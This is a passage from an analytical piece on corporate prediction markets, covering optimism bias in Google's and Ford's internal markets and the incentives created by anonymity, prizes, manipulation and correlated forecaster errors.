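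On questions with five answers, traders instead put too much weight on the middle of the range and too little on both ends, and the best outcome was, if anything, slightly underpriced. Questions about demand usually had five answers, while questions about deadlines usually had two. The difference between the two halves of the table may therefore come partly from the subject and partly from the number of answers.

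The 20% figure is an average across trades, not the share of projects that succeeded. A project with 600 trades therefore counts 20 times as much as one with 30, and employees may have traded most on the projects they argued about most. When Cowgill and colleagues weighted each trade by the number of shares exchanged, the estimated bias across all coded questions dropped from about 10 percentage points to about 4, which is small enough to be due to chance. Larger trades were evidently made at less biased prices. Perhaps people who staked a lot of their balance had thought harder, but the draft doesn't establish the reason.

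### Deadlines compared with everything else

Cowgill and Zitzewitz then estimated the bias separately for each subject, using a regression that predicts a contract's return from how good its outcome was for the company. The regression also controls for two other habits of Google's traders, a preference for buying over selling and a tendency to push prices too far from even odds. The figures below show the overpricing of the best outcome compared with one that is neutral for the company. A negative figure means the best outcome was underpriced.

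| Subject | Questions | Overpricing of the best outcome (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Google, project completion | 38 | 23.9 | 6.8 |
| Google, product quality | 22 | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| Google, demand for products | 51 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Google, external news | 42 | −10.9 | 5.2 |
| Firm X, external events | 945 | −2.1 | 2.1 |

Google's staff were too optimistic about finishing projects and too pessimistic about outside events that affected Google. Both estimates were at least twice their standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary by chance, so they are unlikely to be due to chance alone. The results for demand and quality could easily be due to chance.

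The regression gives a rough correction for this optimism. A price of 80% on a project finishing on time corresponds to a 48% chance, and a price of 50% to a 25% chance. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 38 projects, but they suggest that a director who booked advertising after seeing 80% on the intranet would have had only about an even chance of the project finishing on time.

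The result for product quality doesn't rule out optimism, because its standard error is so large that the true bias could be anything from slight pessimism to 25 points of optimism. In the 2008 draft, Cowgill and colleagues sorted what appear to be the same 60 questions differently, putting schedules and quality ratings in one group and company news, such as whether an office would open in Russia, in another. They found clear optimism in both groups, of 21 and 18 points respectively. All these questions concern things that Google's own employees had to get done, and the evidence of optimism is strongest for deadlines.

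A general calibration check would have missed most of this optimism. Across all 270 questions, Google's contracts traded at an average of 35.7% and paid off 34.2% of the time, and a chart of prices against outcomes shows only slight errors. The errors largely cancel because every overpriced good outcome is matched by an underpriced bad outcome in the same question. Suppose "on time" and "late" both trade at 50% for projects that finish on time a quarter of the time. The "on time" contracts pay off 25% of the time and the "late" contracts 75%, so contracts priced at 50% pay off half the time overall and look well calibrated. The optimism is visible only when outcomes that are good for the company are checked separately from bad ones.

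### Outside events at Firm X

Firm X's markets showed almost no bias towards the company's interests. The estimate in the table is slightly pessimistic, and even with a generous margin for error, any optimism would be no more than about two points. Firm X sells basic materials, so it stood to gain from inflation, which its traders overestimated. But they also overestimated unemployment and underestimated Republican election victories. Cowgill and Zitzewitz coded Republican victories as good for the company because of its owners' politics. They saw no consistent pattern in the traders' errors and concluded that the errors were only slightly more common than chance would produce.

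The difference between the two companies may have causes other than subject matter. Firm X's traders were unusually committed, its market ran for almost five years, and the manager who started it wanted to cure colleagues of overconfidence and make them think in probabilities. Any of these might have kept its prices from being too optimistic.

Google's questions on external news make a better comparison, because they ran on the same trading system, with the same prizes and the same pool of employees. Traders were pessimistic on those questions, so whatever inflated prices on their own deadlines evidently did not carry over to outside news.

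### Car features at Ford

Ford's markets on new car features had some of the least accurate prices in the study. Ford normally used focus groups to learn which features customers would like, but these are expensive and small. Asking employees for their own opinions would cost less but risk bias, so Ford asked them to predict the focus groups' results instead. Each contract named a feature, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, and its price, and paid out if a group's interest reached a set threshold.

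The data cover 48 features and 5,996 trades over 15 days. Contracts returned an average of 10.6 points less than their price, and the error was much larger for mid-range prices. According to the draft's regression, a price of 50% corresponded to a success rate of about 26%, and a price of 70% to about 60%. Features that nearly every trader wanted to buy were priced reasonably, while those that drew both buying and selling seem never to have reached the threshold.

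Cowgill and Zitzewitz found a very similar pattern when they looked only at trades after the hundredth in each contract. This suggests that the high prices were not just a result of contracts starting at 50% and too few people trading to bring them down. A preference for buying is harder to rule out. At Ford, employees who expected a feature to succeed could express that only by buying, so the researchers could not separate optimism from a preference for buying. They could separate the two at Google, where the preference for buying raised prices by less than two points. It would have to be far stronger at Ford to explain the whole error.

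The 2013 draft nonetheless described Ford's feature markets as optimistic, and its abstract named both Google and Ford. The abstract of the Cowgill and Zitzewitz article published in 2015 mentions optimism only at Google, as does the passage from the article's introduction that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015). The article's narrower claim is safer. Ford's staff clearly overrated middling features, but employees who did not know how demanding the threshold was would have made the same mistake even if they felt no loyalty to Ford.

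Ford changed the rules before anyone could see whether its traders would improve. Later contracts paid out according to the final market price instead of the focus group's response, so traders were guessing what their colleagues would think. Even so, Ford said in 2011 that it had dropped a bike carrier and an in-car vacuum based on the trading. That was probably a safe use of a biased market, because customers are unlikely to want a feature that gets a low price even from employees who overrate most features.

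### Was Google just unlucky?

Unforeseeable bad luck at a company can make its prediction market's prices look too optimistic in hindsight. Cowgill and colleagues reject this explanation for Google because the company's share price more than tripled during the period. Most of the rise came in 2005, when the prediction market was also most optimistic.

This is a good reply to the idea that Google as a whole disappointed its staff, but a weaker one about deadlines. Investors care far more about advertising revenue than about whether a chat feature launches in June or August, and a company growing that fast could easily be late with everything. The statistics are more persuasive, because the overpricing of project completion is about three and a half times its standard error, even allowing for the possibility that several projects slipped in the same month for the same reason.

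Bad luck is still a possible explanation, because so much of the bias came from 2005. By the end of that year the market had been open for only three quarters, and only 50 of the coded questions came from that period. A shortage of engineers lasting most of the year could have delayed many projects at once. But it would not explain why some kinds of employee were more optimistic than others, or why prices rose and fell with the stock market.

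### Employees talking up their own projects

Employees might also have bought contracts on their own projects to make those projects appear to be going well. The pattern by subject is consistent with this, since a late launch reflects badly on the employees responsible for it, but they aren't responsible for Apple's products.

The trading records give only modest evidence that employees were optimistic about their own company's projects. Every trade at Google was between two employees, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz could compare their jobs, friendships, offices and hire dates to see who tended to bet on the outcome that was better for Google. They knew which employees worked on which projects, and a survey had asked staff to name their friends at the company.

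People who worked on a project (project insiders) leaned towards optimism about it, but the estimate is only 1.3 times its standard error. Their friends leaned about as far, and the evidence for this is stronger, at 2.1 times the standard error. Both effects were modest. Insiders did not make or lose significantly more than other traders, although one passage of the 2013 draft reports that their returns were lower.

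Insiders and their friends also account for only about 10% of trades. *Corporate prediction markets work well, given time* (2015), an economics blog post, gives them too much of the blame when it summarises the study as finding that Google's bias came from new hires and from people who were too optimistic about their own and their friends' projects. A tenth of the trades can move a thin market briefly, but other employees had every reason to correct the price, and for much of 2005 they didn't.

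The friends' behaviour also complicates the idea of a deliberate campaign. An engineer on another team has little to gain when a friend's project appears to be on schedule. She may be doing the friend a favour, but it seems just as likely that she heard about the project over lunch from someone who sincerely believes in it. Office talk clearly mattered in these markets, since employees who sat close together tended to trade alike.

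Employees did not always flatter their managers. Google failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for an important new project, and traders bet heavily against its succeeding. After so many failures, betting against the target took no courage and little insight. One of Google's senior executives told a company-wide meeting, to laughter, "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company." Management then changed its plans for the job and filled it the following quarter.

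Many of the people who traded against the optimists had relevant knowledge but no personal stake. The 2013 draft reports that longer-serving software engineers at the Mountain View headquarters were less optimistic than other traders and made more money. Programmers earned higher returns, but they may not have been less optimistic as a group. The 2008 draft found that they traded optimistically, and the 2013 draft's estimate of their optimism is close to zero, but neither estimate is statistically significant. There is therefore better evidence linking lower optimism to long service and to working at headquarters than to programming.

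These sceptics had a limited ability to correct prices because every trader started the quarter with the same number of Goobles. A sceptic who had been right about ten late projects had no more to bet than a newcomer who had expected all ten to finish on time. In an ordinary financial market, a trader with such a large edge could borrow money or keep reinvesting her winnings.

### Optimism after a good day for the shares

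The best evidence that at least some of the optimism was sincere comes from Google's share price. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that after a day when the shares rose 2%, a fairly ordinary gain for Google at the time, contracts on good outcomes traded 3 to 4 points higher than usual. The effect held after they controlled for the wider stock market and the day of the week, but it was gone a day later.

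When the share price rose, buyers paid more for the contracts, but the contracts did not pay off more often. If the rise had reflected real news about the company, they would have paid off more often, and buyers would have done no worse than usual. A wish to impress a director doesn't explain the higher prices either, because that motive doesn't change from day to day with the share price. The researchers concluded that employees' mood rose and fell across the whole company.

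Cowgill and Zitzewitz report in *Stock Compensation and Employee Attention* that on days when a company's shares rise, its employees are more satisfied with their jobs, work shorter hours, and hold more optimistically biased beliefs about the firm's performance. The effects last one or two business days, and many are stronger among employees who already hold more of the company's shares and options.

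The share-price result shows that mood could move prices in Google's prediction markets, but mood can account for only a small part of the overpricing. Even if Google's shares had done all their tripling in 2005, they would have risen by an average of about 0.6% per trading day. At the rate in the 2013 draft, that would add roughly one point to the price of a good outcome. Deadlines were overpriced by 24 points, so most of the optimism was there on ordinary days too.

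### New hires and targets meant to be missed

New Google employees traded more optimistically than longer-serving colleagues, and the difference was greatest for questions about demand and deadlines. Most of Google's new hires at the time came straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they may not have realised the extent to which deadlines are goals rather than forecasts.

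Google advised staff to set targets that they would meet about 65% of the time, on the view that a team that hits every target has aimed too low. A recent graduate who hears a launch date at a company meeting and treats it as a forecast will therefore pay too much for a prediction market contract on the product launching by that date.

This explanation doesn't require anyone to be dishonest or vain, but it does not fit the prices very well, because traders generally did not take targets literally. On questions with two answers, they gave the good outcome an average chance of 46%. This was more accurate than the official 65% but still too high, since the good outcome happened only about 20% of the time. The comparison is loose, because some of those questions were not about targets and the averages count trades instead of projects. But it suggests that most traders knew targets were ambitious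 and still underestimated how ambitious they were.

New hires were a minority of the traders at Google, who had on average worked there longer than other employees. If less experienced employees are more optimistic, a poll of all staff would probably have produced more optimistic forecasts than the market did.

### How the bias faded

The optimism shrank as the market aged. In the 2013 draft's estimates, good outcomes were overpriced by about 21 points when the market opened in April 2005, and by September 2007 the bias had disappeared. The 2008 draft's figures for each year show a less tidy decline:

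| Year | Coded questions | Overpricing of the best outcome (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2005 (from April) | 50 | 21.0 | 6.5 |
| 2006 | 67 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 2007 (to September) | 44 | 8.6 | 6.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement came between 2005 and 2006. The figure for 2007 could be anywhere from zero to 20. These estimates combine every subject, so if Google asked fewer questions about deadlines after the first year, the average would have improved even if employees had learned nothing. The fall in optimism is probably real, but the 2007 figure is too uncertain to show that it "disappeared".

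Experience generally improved trading, but Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that optimism depended more on a trader's past success than on how much they had traded. Traders with a profitable record bet against good outcomes much more than others did, while those who had only made a lot of trades were hardly less optimistic than beginners. Only 36% of the traders in one quarter traded again in the next, and those with better results were more likely to return.

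The market could therefore improve without most of Google's employees becoming more realistic. An employee who lost her Goobles betting that three late projects would launch on time, and then quit trading, would stop pushing prices up, but she might still believe launch dates. Quarterly questions sped up the market's improvement by giving traders up to ten rounds of results in two and a half years.

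More trading on a question did not obviously reduce optimism. The first few trades showed none, while trades after the hundredth showed about 16 points. Enthusiasm may have built up as colleagues joined in. But only 46 of the 157 coded questions reached a hundred trades, and these popular questions may have attracted more wishful thinking from the start. The 2008 draft, which split trades by date instead, found that optimism was somewhat lower in the last month of each quarter than in the first. Both results could be true if the bias fell as deadlines approached but was always greatest for the projects people most liked to bet on.

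Google's market may also be better than the typical corporate prediction market. *Corporate prediction markets work well, given time* notes that the researchers could study only companies willing to share their data, and that markets that work badly are unlikely to last long enough to be studied. Google's market survived its first year, when its prices on the company's own projects were most misleading.

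## Do anonymity and prizes get employees to say what they believe?

Anonymity helps employees who are afraid to forecast honestly, but it does little to stop those who would gain from a false forecast. Suppose an engineer privately gives her project a 30% chance of shipping in September but reports 80%. She may fear her manager's reaction to the lower figure. She may want to raise the published forecast to protect the project's budget. Or she may have a stake in the launch through a bonus, shares or an earlier bet. Hiding her name removes only the fear, and it makes inflating the forecast safer because nobody can trace the false figure to her.

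When accuracy earns a prize, employees who misstate their beliefs reduce their chance of winning, whatever their motive. Whether that is enough to deter them depends on what they gain by lying.

### Who can see the names

Companies have rarely offered complete anonymity. HP's traders were anonymous, but Chen and Plott gave each one an ID number that everyone in the market could see and follow. Google published league tables of its best traders. Firm X paid no prizes and instead publicised its most successful traders, a reward that required identifying them.

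| Arrangement | Who can link a forecast to a person | Can the company give more weight to accurate forecasters? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full anonymity | Nobody | No | Nobody builds up a record or can collect a prize for accuracy |
| Lasting pseudonyms | Officially nobody | Yes | A long record contains clues to its owner |
| Names hidden from managers only | An administrator or an outside firm | Yes | Staff have to trust whoever holds the names |

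Full anonymity protects a dissenter best, but it prevents management from telling good forecasters from bad ones. Knowing who forecasts well would be useful, since Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that traders with high past returns at Google, at Firm X and in Ford's sales markets went on to earn high returns.

Pseudonyms let a company track each employee's accuracy, but every forecast added to the record also helps to identify the forecaster. If "Trader 17" does well only on questions about payments software and never trades in the first two weeks of August, anyone with access to the holiday calendar can narrow down who it is. Hiding names only from managers avoids publishing this record. That works if employees believe the administrator will refuse when a vice-president asks for a name, but employees who already distrust management may not believe it.

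### How a team of ten can find its dissenter

In a small team, people can often guess who made a pessimistic forecast even if the software hides names. Suppose a poll shows a team of ten that, on average, they put the chance of a September launch at 75%. If nine members tell each other they said 80%, they can work out that the tenth said 30%, because the ten forecasts add up to 750 and their nine account for 720.

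A market gives weaker clues to a trader's identity. Suppose the price falls from 50 cents to 30 on a Tuesday afternoon, and the manager remembers that one engineer complained about testing in May. If he thinks she is six times as likely as each of her nine colleagues to have placed the bet that moved the price, the chance that it was her is 6 in 15, or 40%. If he then learns that four of the others were on a flight at the time, the chance rises to 6 in 11, or 55%. He couldn't prove that she placed the bet, but he could still leave her off the next project.

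The organiser can make it harder to guess who made a forecast by publishing prices once a week, or by withholding averages until enough people have answered. Delay is a drawback in a market, because traders can't respond to news they haven't seen. Letting other departments take part works better. At Google, where any employee could trade, people on a project and their friends made only about a tenth of the trades, so a bet against a project could have come from almost anyone. A company can't do this with a confidential project that only ten people know about, so anonymity is weakest on the projects where outsiders are also least able to supply the bad news.

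### What anonymity does to judgement

People may also take less care over a judgement that nobody can trace to them. In *Effects of Rater Accountability*, 247 undergraduates watched videotaped scenes of four simulated subordinates and rated their performance. The researchers set each subordinate's true performance by varying the mix of good and bad scenes. Students who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing rated more accurately.

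The students answered to an experimenter who had no interest in a flattering answer, whereas an employee may answer to a boss who has promised the board a September launch. Scoring forecasts may provide some of the discipline of accountability even when they are anonymous, because forecasters know the outcome will show whether they were right.

Anonymity can also change how managers respond. *The Effect of Anonymity in Upward Performance Evaluations* found that when subordinates volunteered negative feedback, managers changed their behaviour less if the feedback was anonymous. Making feedback mandatory reduced this effect, perhaps because managers can dismiss a few anonymous volunteers as malcontents more easily than feedback from a group in which everyone had to answer.

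This is a reason to ask everyone on a team for a forecast instead of waiting for volunteers as Google did. Asking everyone also gives dissenters some protection, because taking part no longer marks them as people with a complaint. But both experiments were about rating people's performance, so they don't show how much more honestly employees forecast their own company's projects when their names are hidden.

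### Can one trader move the price?

The early evidence on manipulation was reassuring. Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published a laboratory experiment in 2006 in which people traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of the traders knew one amount it would not pay, and the other half knew another, so together they had enough information to work out what it would pay. In some sessions, the experimenters gave certain traders extra pay for high prices. These traders made higher offers, but the others adjusted the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the market was no less accurate.

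Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, used a mathematical model to explain how manipulation might improve accuracy. Their manipulator wants the price to match a target, and his dislike of any gap grows with the square of its size. Other traders know the target's average value but not the target itself. If everyone expects a project's manager to push its price up by about ten cents, they allow for ten cents, and the expected push has no effect. Only the unpredictable part of the manipulation moves the price, and anyone who knows the true value can profit by trading against it. A less predictable manipulator therefore makes it more profitable to become informed, and prices can end up more accurate on average than without him.

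The argument holds only if other people can learn the truth and have enough money to act on it. On a confidential project, the manipulator's teammates may be the only people who can learn the truth.

Deck, Lin and Porter (2010), in *Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets*, found in the laboratory that single-minded, well-funded manipulators could make a market's prices uninformative and mislead people who relied on them. The manipulation mainly affected completed trades, while the outstanding bids and asks stayed informative. That would help a company running a double auction, but a simple automated market maker like the one Ford used has no outstanding offers.

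In *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Huang and Shoham analyse a trader who wants the highest possible price, whatever it costs him. In their model of a market scoring rule, he trades as if he had one of the most favourable pieces of private information, varying which one he pretends to have. They propose limiting how far a single trade can move the price. Inside a company, this limit would also slow down an honest engineer who has discovered a serious fault.

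The largest field test suggests that even a small, arbitrary push to a market's price can last for months. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, used 817 markets on Manifold, a public website where people trade in a currency called mana. They randomly chose whether to raise each price by five percentage points, lower it by five, or leave it alone. They had no information about the questions, so an efficient market should have completely reversed the change. They left out markets that would have cost more than 200 mana (about $2) to move.

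After a week, other traders had reversed only 25% of the push. They had reversed 31% after 30 days and about 41% after 60 days in markets that were still open. Rasooly and Rozzi found that traders reversed 33% of the push within a week in markets with an above-median number of traders, compared with 17% in the others. On questions that also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, they reversed 47%, compared with 23% on the rest. These differences were of borderline statistical significance, and other features of the busier markets could explain them, but they fit the researchers' model, in which traders who have no other source of information treat the price as evidence, so a false price changes their beliefs and they see less reason to correct it.

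A company's market on its own projects is usually small and has no outside forecast to compare with, and pushes to the price lasted longest in markets like that. The average Manifold market in the experiment had 27 traders, more than most of HP's. But the pushes were only five points, which left prices looking plausible, and the experiment doesn't show whether a 30-point push would last as well.

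Some traders mislead others only to make money in the market itself. The engineer might buy Yes shares to suggest she has good news, wait for colleagues to follow her, and then buy No shares cheaply. The computer scientist Rahul Sami said in a University of Michigan article that such bluffing "defeats the purpose" of a prediction market. He and Stanko Dimitrov proposed charging people for later trades, which reduces the reward for waiting.

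In *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Jian and Sami (2012) looked for this behaviour in laboratory markets that used scoring rules. They varied whether people traded in a fixed order or whenever they liked, and how their information fitted together. Theory predicted more bluffing and more delay when information was complementary, meaning roughly that one person's information is more useful once another's is known. With a fixed order, there was more delay but no increase in bluffing. When people traded freely, as they do in most company markets, neither prediction held. Fixed-order markets were more accurate, and whether people bought shares or typed in probabilities made no significant difference. Bluffing for profit therefore seems a smaller worry for a company than inflated forecasts from employees who have a reason outside the market to want a high number.

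Managers may ignore a market they only suspect is being manipulated. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, ran an experiment on managers who could base their decisions on market prices. When manipulators were present, the managers made too little use of the information in the prices. Suspicion led to worse decisions even when nobody was manipulating the market. Anonymity may increase this suspicion, because a manager who dislikes a price can blame it on somebody with a grudge.

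### Betting on something you can change

Employees can also change the outcome they are betting on. The engineer who holds 85 No shares will collect about $85 if the project is late, and she could make it late by taking an extra week over a code review. This differs from trading to move the price, because her forecast may prove accurate.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, built a model of this problem. Each trader in it decides how many shares to hold and how much effort to put into helping or hindering the project. Effort is costly, and each additional bit costs more than the last. The result is that anyone who bets on success helps the project and anyone who bets on failure hinders it. Under the model's assumptions about risk, each trader keeps adding effort until

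cost of a little more effort = (own belief − price) / aversion to risk

A positive answer means helping and a negative one means hindering, so traders who disagree most with the price interfere most.

Suppose two equally cautious employees put the chance of success at 40% and 10%. In the model, the price is then about 21 cents. The optimist is 19 points above the price and the pessimist 11 points below it, so the optimist pushes harder for success than the pessimist does for failure, and the project becomes somewhat more likely to succeed. If their beliefs were 60% and 90%, the price would be about 79 cents, the pessimist would be further from it, and the project would become less likely to succeed. Together, two such traders always move the chance of success towards 50%, but never past it. Much of their effort is wasted because they work against each other.

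Ottaviani and Sørensen did not measure how often employees sabotage projects to win bets. It is probably rare with prizes as small as the ones companies have offered. Few engineers would risk their reputation for $85, and most have a much larger interest in their project's success. But larger prizes increase the danger, so a company can't simply fix weak incentives by offering $10,000 a question. Anonymity increases it too, because nobody can see that the person who held up a review had bet on a delay. If names are hidden only from managers, an administrator could still check for suspicious bets. Banning project members from betting against their own project would prevent sabotage for profit, but it would silence the people most likely to know that the project is in trouble.

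### Play money and real money

Larger stakes might be unnecessary if people forecast just as well for play money. Emile Servan-Schreiber, who ran a play-money market called NewsFutures, bet the economist Justin Wolfers a bottle of wine that they do. *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared NewsFutures with TradeSports, a real-money exchange, on 208 American football games in the autumn of 2003, using each market's last price before noon on the day of the game.

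| Measure | TradeSports (real money) | NewsFutures (play money) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average price of the favourite | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Favourites that won | 65.9% | 66.8% |
| Average error (lower is better) | 0.439 | 0.436 |
| Root mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.468 | 0.467 |

The differences in accuracy were far too small to be statistically significant. The test did detect a slight advantage for NewsFutures over the average forecast of people in an online football contest, so it would probably have detected a large advantage for real money.

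Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives people a stronger reason to look for information, but it also gives more influence to people who are rich for reasons unrelated to forecasting. On a play-money exchange, people can become rich only by forecasting correctly. NewsFutures also offered some reward, since its richest players could bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars.

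Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, draws a stronger conclusion from the contest: "Money did not matter at all." He also cites Hypermind, the play-money market he launched in 2014, which pays out $5,000 a year in prizes. He reports that on four political upsets in 2016 and 2017, it was 16% more accurate than PredictIt and 17% more accurate than Betfair, both real-money markets. Four events is a very small sample, and he has made his living from prediction markets for 25 years. In a broader comparison, Hypermind (2026) reports that its market was about as accurate as Polymarket and Kalshi, the largest real-money platforms.

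Other evidence favours real money. One statistical comparison found real-money markets significantly more accurate on events outside sport. The economist Christoph Siemroth argues that traders with more to invest have a stronger reason to research the outcome, so their larger bets can make the price more accurate. He makes an exception for when the people with the largest stakes start out with the worst information.

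Few employers would ask staff to gamble their own savings, so for a company the choice is mostly theoretical. Modest prizes can be enough for people who enjoy forecasting, but that finding comes from football fans trading on public information, who didn't risk offending a boss or hurting their own project. An employee who wants a lot of money for what she knows might also prefer a public market, where her company wouldn't learn who was trading.

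### A $100 prize and $400,000 in shares

Google's prize budget was $10,000 a quarter, or about $25 to $100 per active trader. The organisers converted Goobles into raffle tickets, so traders who doubled their Goobles doubled their chance of a prize. Cowgill and Zitzewitz explain that a prize for the top trader alone would have made long shots too attractive, because a mid-ranked trader would lose nothing by gambling on a jump to first place. Ford offered smaller prizes, raffling several $100 gift certificates.

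Many employees have far more at stake in their company's shares than in forecasting prizes. Suppose the engineer owns $400,000 worth of shares, and a successful September launch would raise their value by 1%, or $4,000. That is at least 40 times what she could expect from a quarter of good forecasting at Google. But she gains the $4,000 if the launch succeeds, whatever she forecast. If her forecast can't affect the launch or the share price, the shares give her no reason to lie, and even a $25 prize gives her a reason to be honest.

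The shares become a problem when she thinks that managers will act on the forecast. Suppose a prediction poll pays her $100 × (1 − squared error) on this one question, and she believes that the chance of success is 30%. Suppose also that for every 10 points she adds to her forecast, management becomes a little more willing to keep funding the project, which raises the chance of a successful launch by 0.2 percentage points. That is worth $8 to her. Leaving aside the tiny effect on the prize itself, her expected rewards are:

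| Her forecast | Expected prize | Expected gain on shares from exaggerating | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% (honest) | $79 | $0 | $79 |
| 50% | $75 | $16 | $91 |
| 70% | $63 | $32 | $95 |
| 80% | $54 | $40 | $94 |
| 100% | $30 | $56 | $86 |

She does best by reporting 70%. A small exaggeration costs almost nothing under a squared penalty, so she always gains by exaggerating a little if her forecast has any influence. In general, her best exaggeration is

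(gain on shares × influence) / (2 × prize)

where influence is the increase in the chance of success for each unit added to her forecast. Here that is 4,000 × 0.02 / 200, or 0.4, which is 40 percentage points. If the company averaged so many forecasts that hers had a tenth of the influence, she would exaggerate by only 4 points. A prize of $1,000 would have the same effect. But if the $100 had to cover all of the roughly 27 questions that Google asked in a quarter, each would be worth less than $4, and she would do best by reporting 100%.

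These figures assume that she cares only about money and expects a high forecast to raise the value of her shares. Many people would give up $16 rather than lie. And if she thinks a faulty launch would cause a scandal and halve the share price, her shares instead give her a reason to report the bad news and perhaps to exaggerate it.

She could also bet against the project to insure her shares, but at this scale the effect is negligible. If the shares are all she owns and she has the logarithmic attitude to risk that Wolfers and Zitzewitz considered, the $4,000 would lower the forecast that is best for her to submit from 30% to only 29.8%. If the launch would double her wealth, that forecast would fall to about 18%, because a prize would be worth much more to her after a failure.

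Anonymity changes none of these calculations, because her shares pay the same whether or not anyone knows what she forecast. The calculations also assume that she knows her true belief is 30%. If owning the shares has made her more optimistic, she may report 60% in good faith, and neither anonymity nor a bigger prize will make her correct it.

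## When do colleagues' errors fail to cancel out?

Colleagues' errors fail to cancel out when most of the errors are in the same direction. If one engineer expects a launch too early and another too late, their average will probably be closer to the truth than either forecast. But if 500 employees sincerely expect testing to take about three weeks and it takes seven, their average forecast will still be about four weeks too short.

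### Five hundred colleagues worth five forecasters

Suppose n colleagues each forecast the week in which a project will ship. Each person's error is a bias, b, plus an individual error. The bias is the same for everyone on every project, such as a habit of expecting launches too early. The individual error differs from person to person, averages zero over many projects and has variance s². The average forecast misses by b plus the average of the individual errors, so its expected squared error is b² plus the variance of that average.

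If the individual errors were unrelated, this variance would be s²/n. But people who trust the same supplier's promise will be wrong together when the supplier is late. Let r be the correlation between any two people's individual errors. The variance of the average comes from adding up n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², then dividing by n²:

[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

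The full formula is therefore

expected squared error = b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding people shrinks only the (1 − r)/n term. Suppose staff expect projects to ship four weeks too early on average, their individual errors have a standard deviation of five weeks (so s² is 25), and r is 0.2:

| Colleagues | Independent forecasters they are worth | Expected squared error | Typical error (weeks) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
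| 1 | 1.0 | 41.0 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 23.0 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 21.4 | 4.6 |
| 500 | 5.0 | 21.0 | 4.6 |

The second column is n/[1 + (n − 1)r], the number of people with unrelated errors whose average would vary as much as the group's. For 500 colleagues it is 500/100.8, or 4.96, and it cannot exceed 1/r, here 5. Clemen and Winkler (1985) reached the same general conclusion in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

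The effective number of forecasters doesn't account for b, which contributes 16 to the squared error in every row. Even with r at zero, the average forecast of 500 colleagues would still be about four weeks out. Shared bias also persists in probability forecasts. If staff overstate every project's chance of finishing on time by 24 percentage points, roughly Google's figure, the bias adds 0.24², or about 0.06, to their Brier score however many take part.

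On a single project, a company can't distinguish shared bias (b) from correlation between colleagues' errors (r), because either can make everyone wrong in the same direction. Over many projects, it can measure b and subtract it from forecasts. It can't remove correlated errors this way, because they make staff too hopeful about one project and too gloomy about the next.

An r of 0.2 is reasonable for people answering varied questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At those correlations, a crowd of any size would be at most as accurate as three to ten independent people. Professional economists' errors are much more alike. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) reports estimated correlations of 0.80 for economic growth and 0.58 for inflation in one-quarter-ahead forecasts from a survey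 of American forecasters that began in 1968. Averaging five forecasters rather than using one reduced the squared error by 16% for growth and 34% for inflation, but going from five to fifteen gained only another three to six percentage points.

Those correlations can arise without economists copying each other, because a recession that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecast wrong in the same direction. A competitor's surprise price cut would have done the same to HP's markets and its official forecasts. Diebold and colleagues also assume that forecasters are unbiased, so their method counts any constant bias as correlation. But they prove that the formula holds even when some pairs of people are more alike than others, if r is suitably averaged over all pairs and the result is averaged over all groups of a given size. In any such crowd, adding an eleventh person helps, on average,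 only 1.8% as much as adding the second did.

### What disagreement can and cannot promise

Scott Page of the University of Michigan teaches an equation called the diversity prediction theorem:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

Here the crowd's forecast is the plain average of the individual forecasts, and diversity is their average squared distance from it. Page's example is the contest to guess a steer's weight that the statistician Francis Galton made famous. The average individual squared error was 2,956.0, the diversity was 2,955.4, and the crowd's squared error was 0.6.

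The theorem is true of any set of numbers, so it can't promise that more diversity will improve a forecast. Suppose a project takes 20 weeks, and three colleagues forecast 10, 13 and 16. A fourth colleague then joins them:

| Forecasts (weeks) | Crowd's forecast | Average individual squared error | Diversity | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10, 13, 16 | 13 | 55.0 | 6.0 | 49 |
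| 10, 13, 16 and 25 | 16 | 47.5 | 31.5 | 16 |
| 10, 13, 16 and 1 | 10 | 131.5 | 31.5 | 100 |

The newcomer raises diversity by the same amount whether she says 25 or 1, but an answer of 25 cuts the crowd's error by two-thirds, while an answer of 1 doubles it. Romaniega (2023) makes this objection at length in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*. He quotes a lecture in which Page said that a large collective error requires low diversity, a claim that doesn't follow from the equation. He also acknowledges that Page is more careful in a later book, which warns against choosing a group for its diversity alone.

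The theorem guarantees that the crowd's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error, but the crowd can still do worse than its best member. In the first row, the colleague who said 16 was closer than the crowd. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) showed that a simple average isn't always the wise choice when the alternative is an individual picked for skill, although there is always some weighting, fixed in advance, that is.

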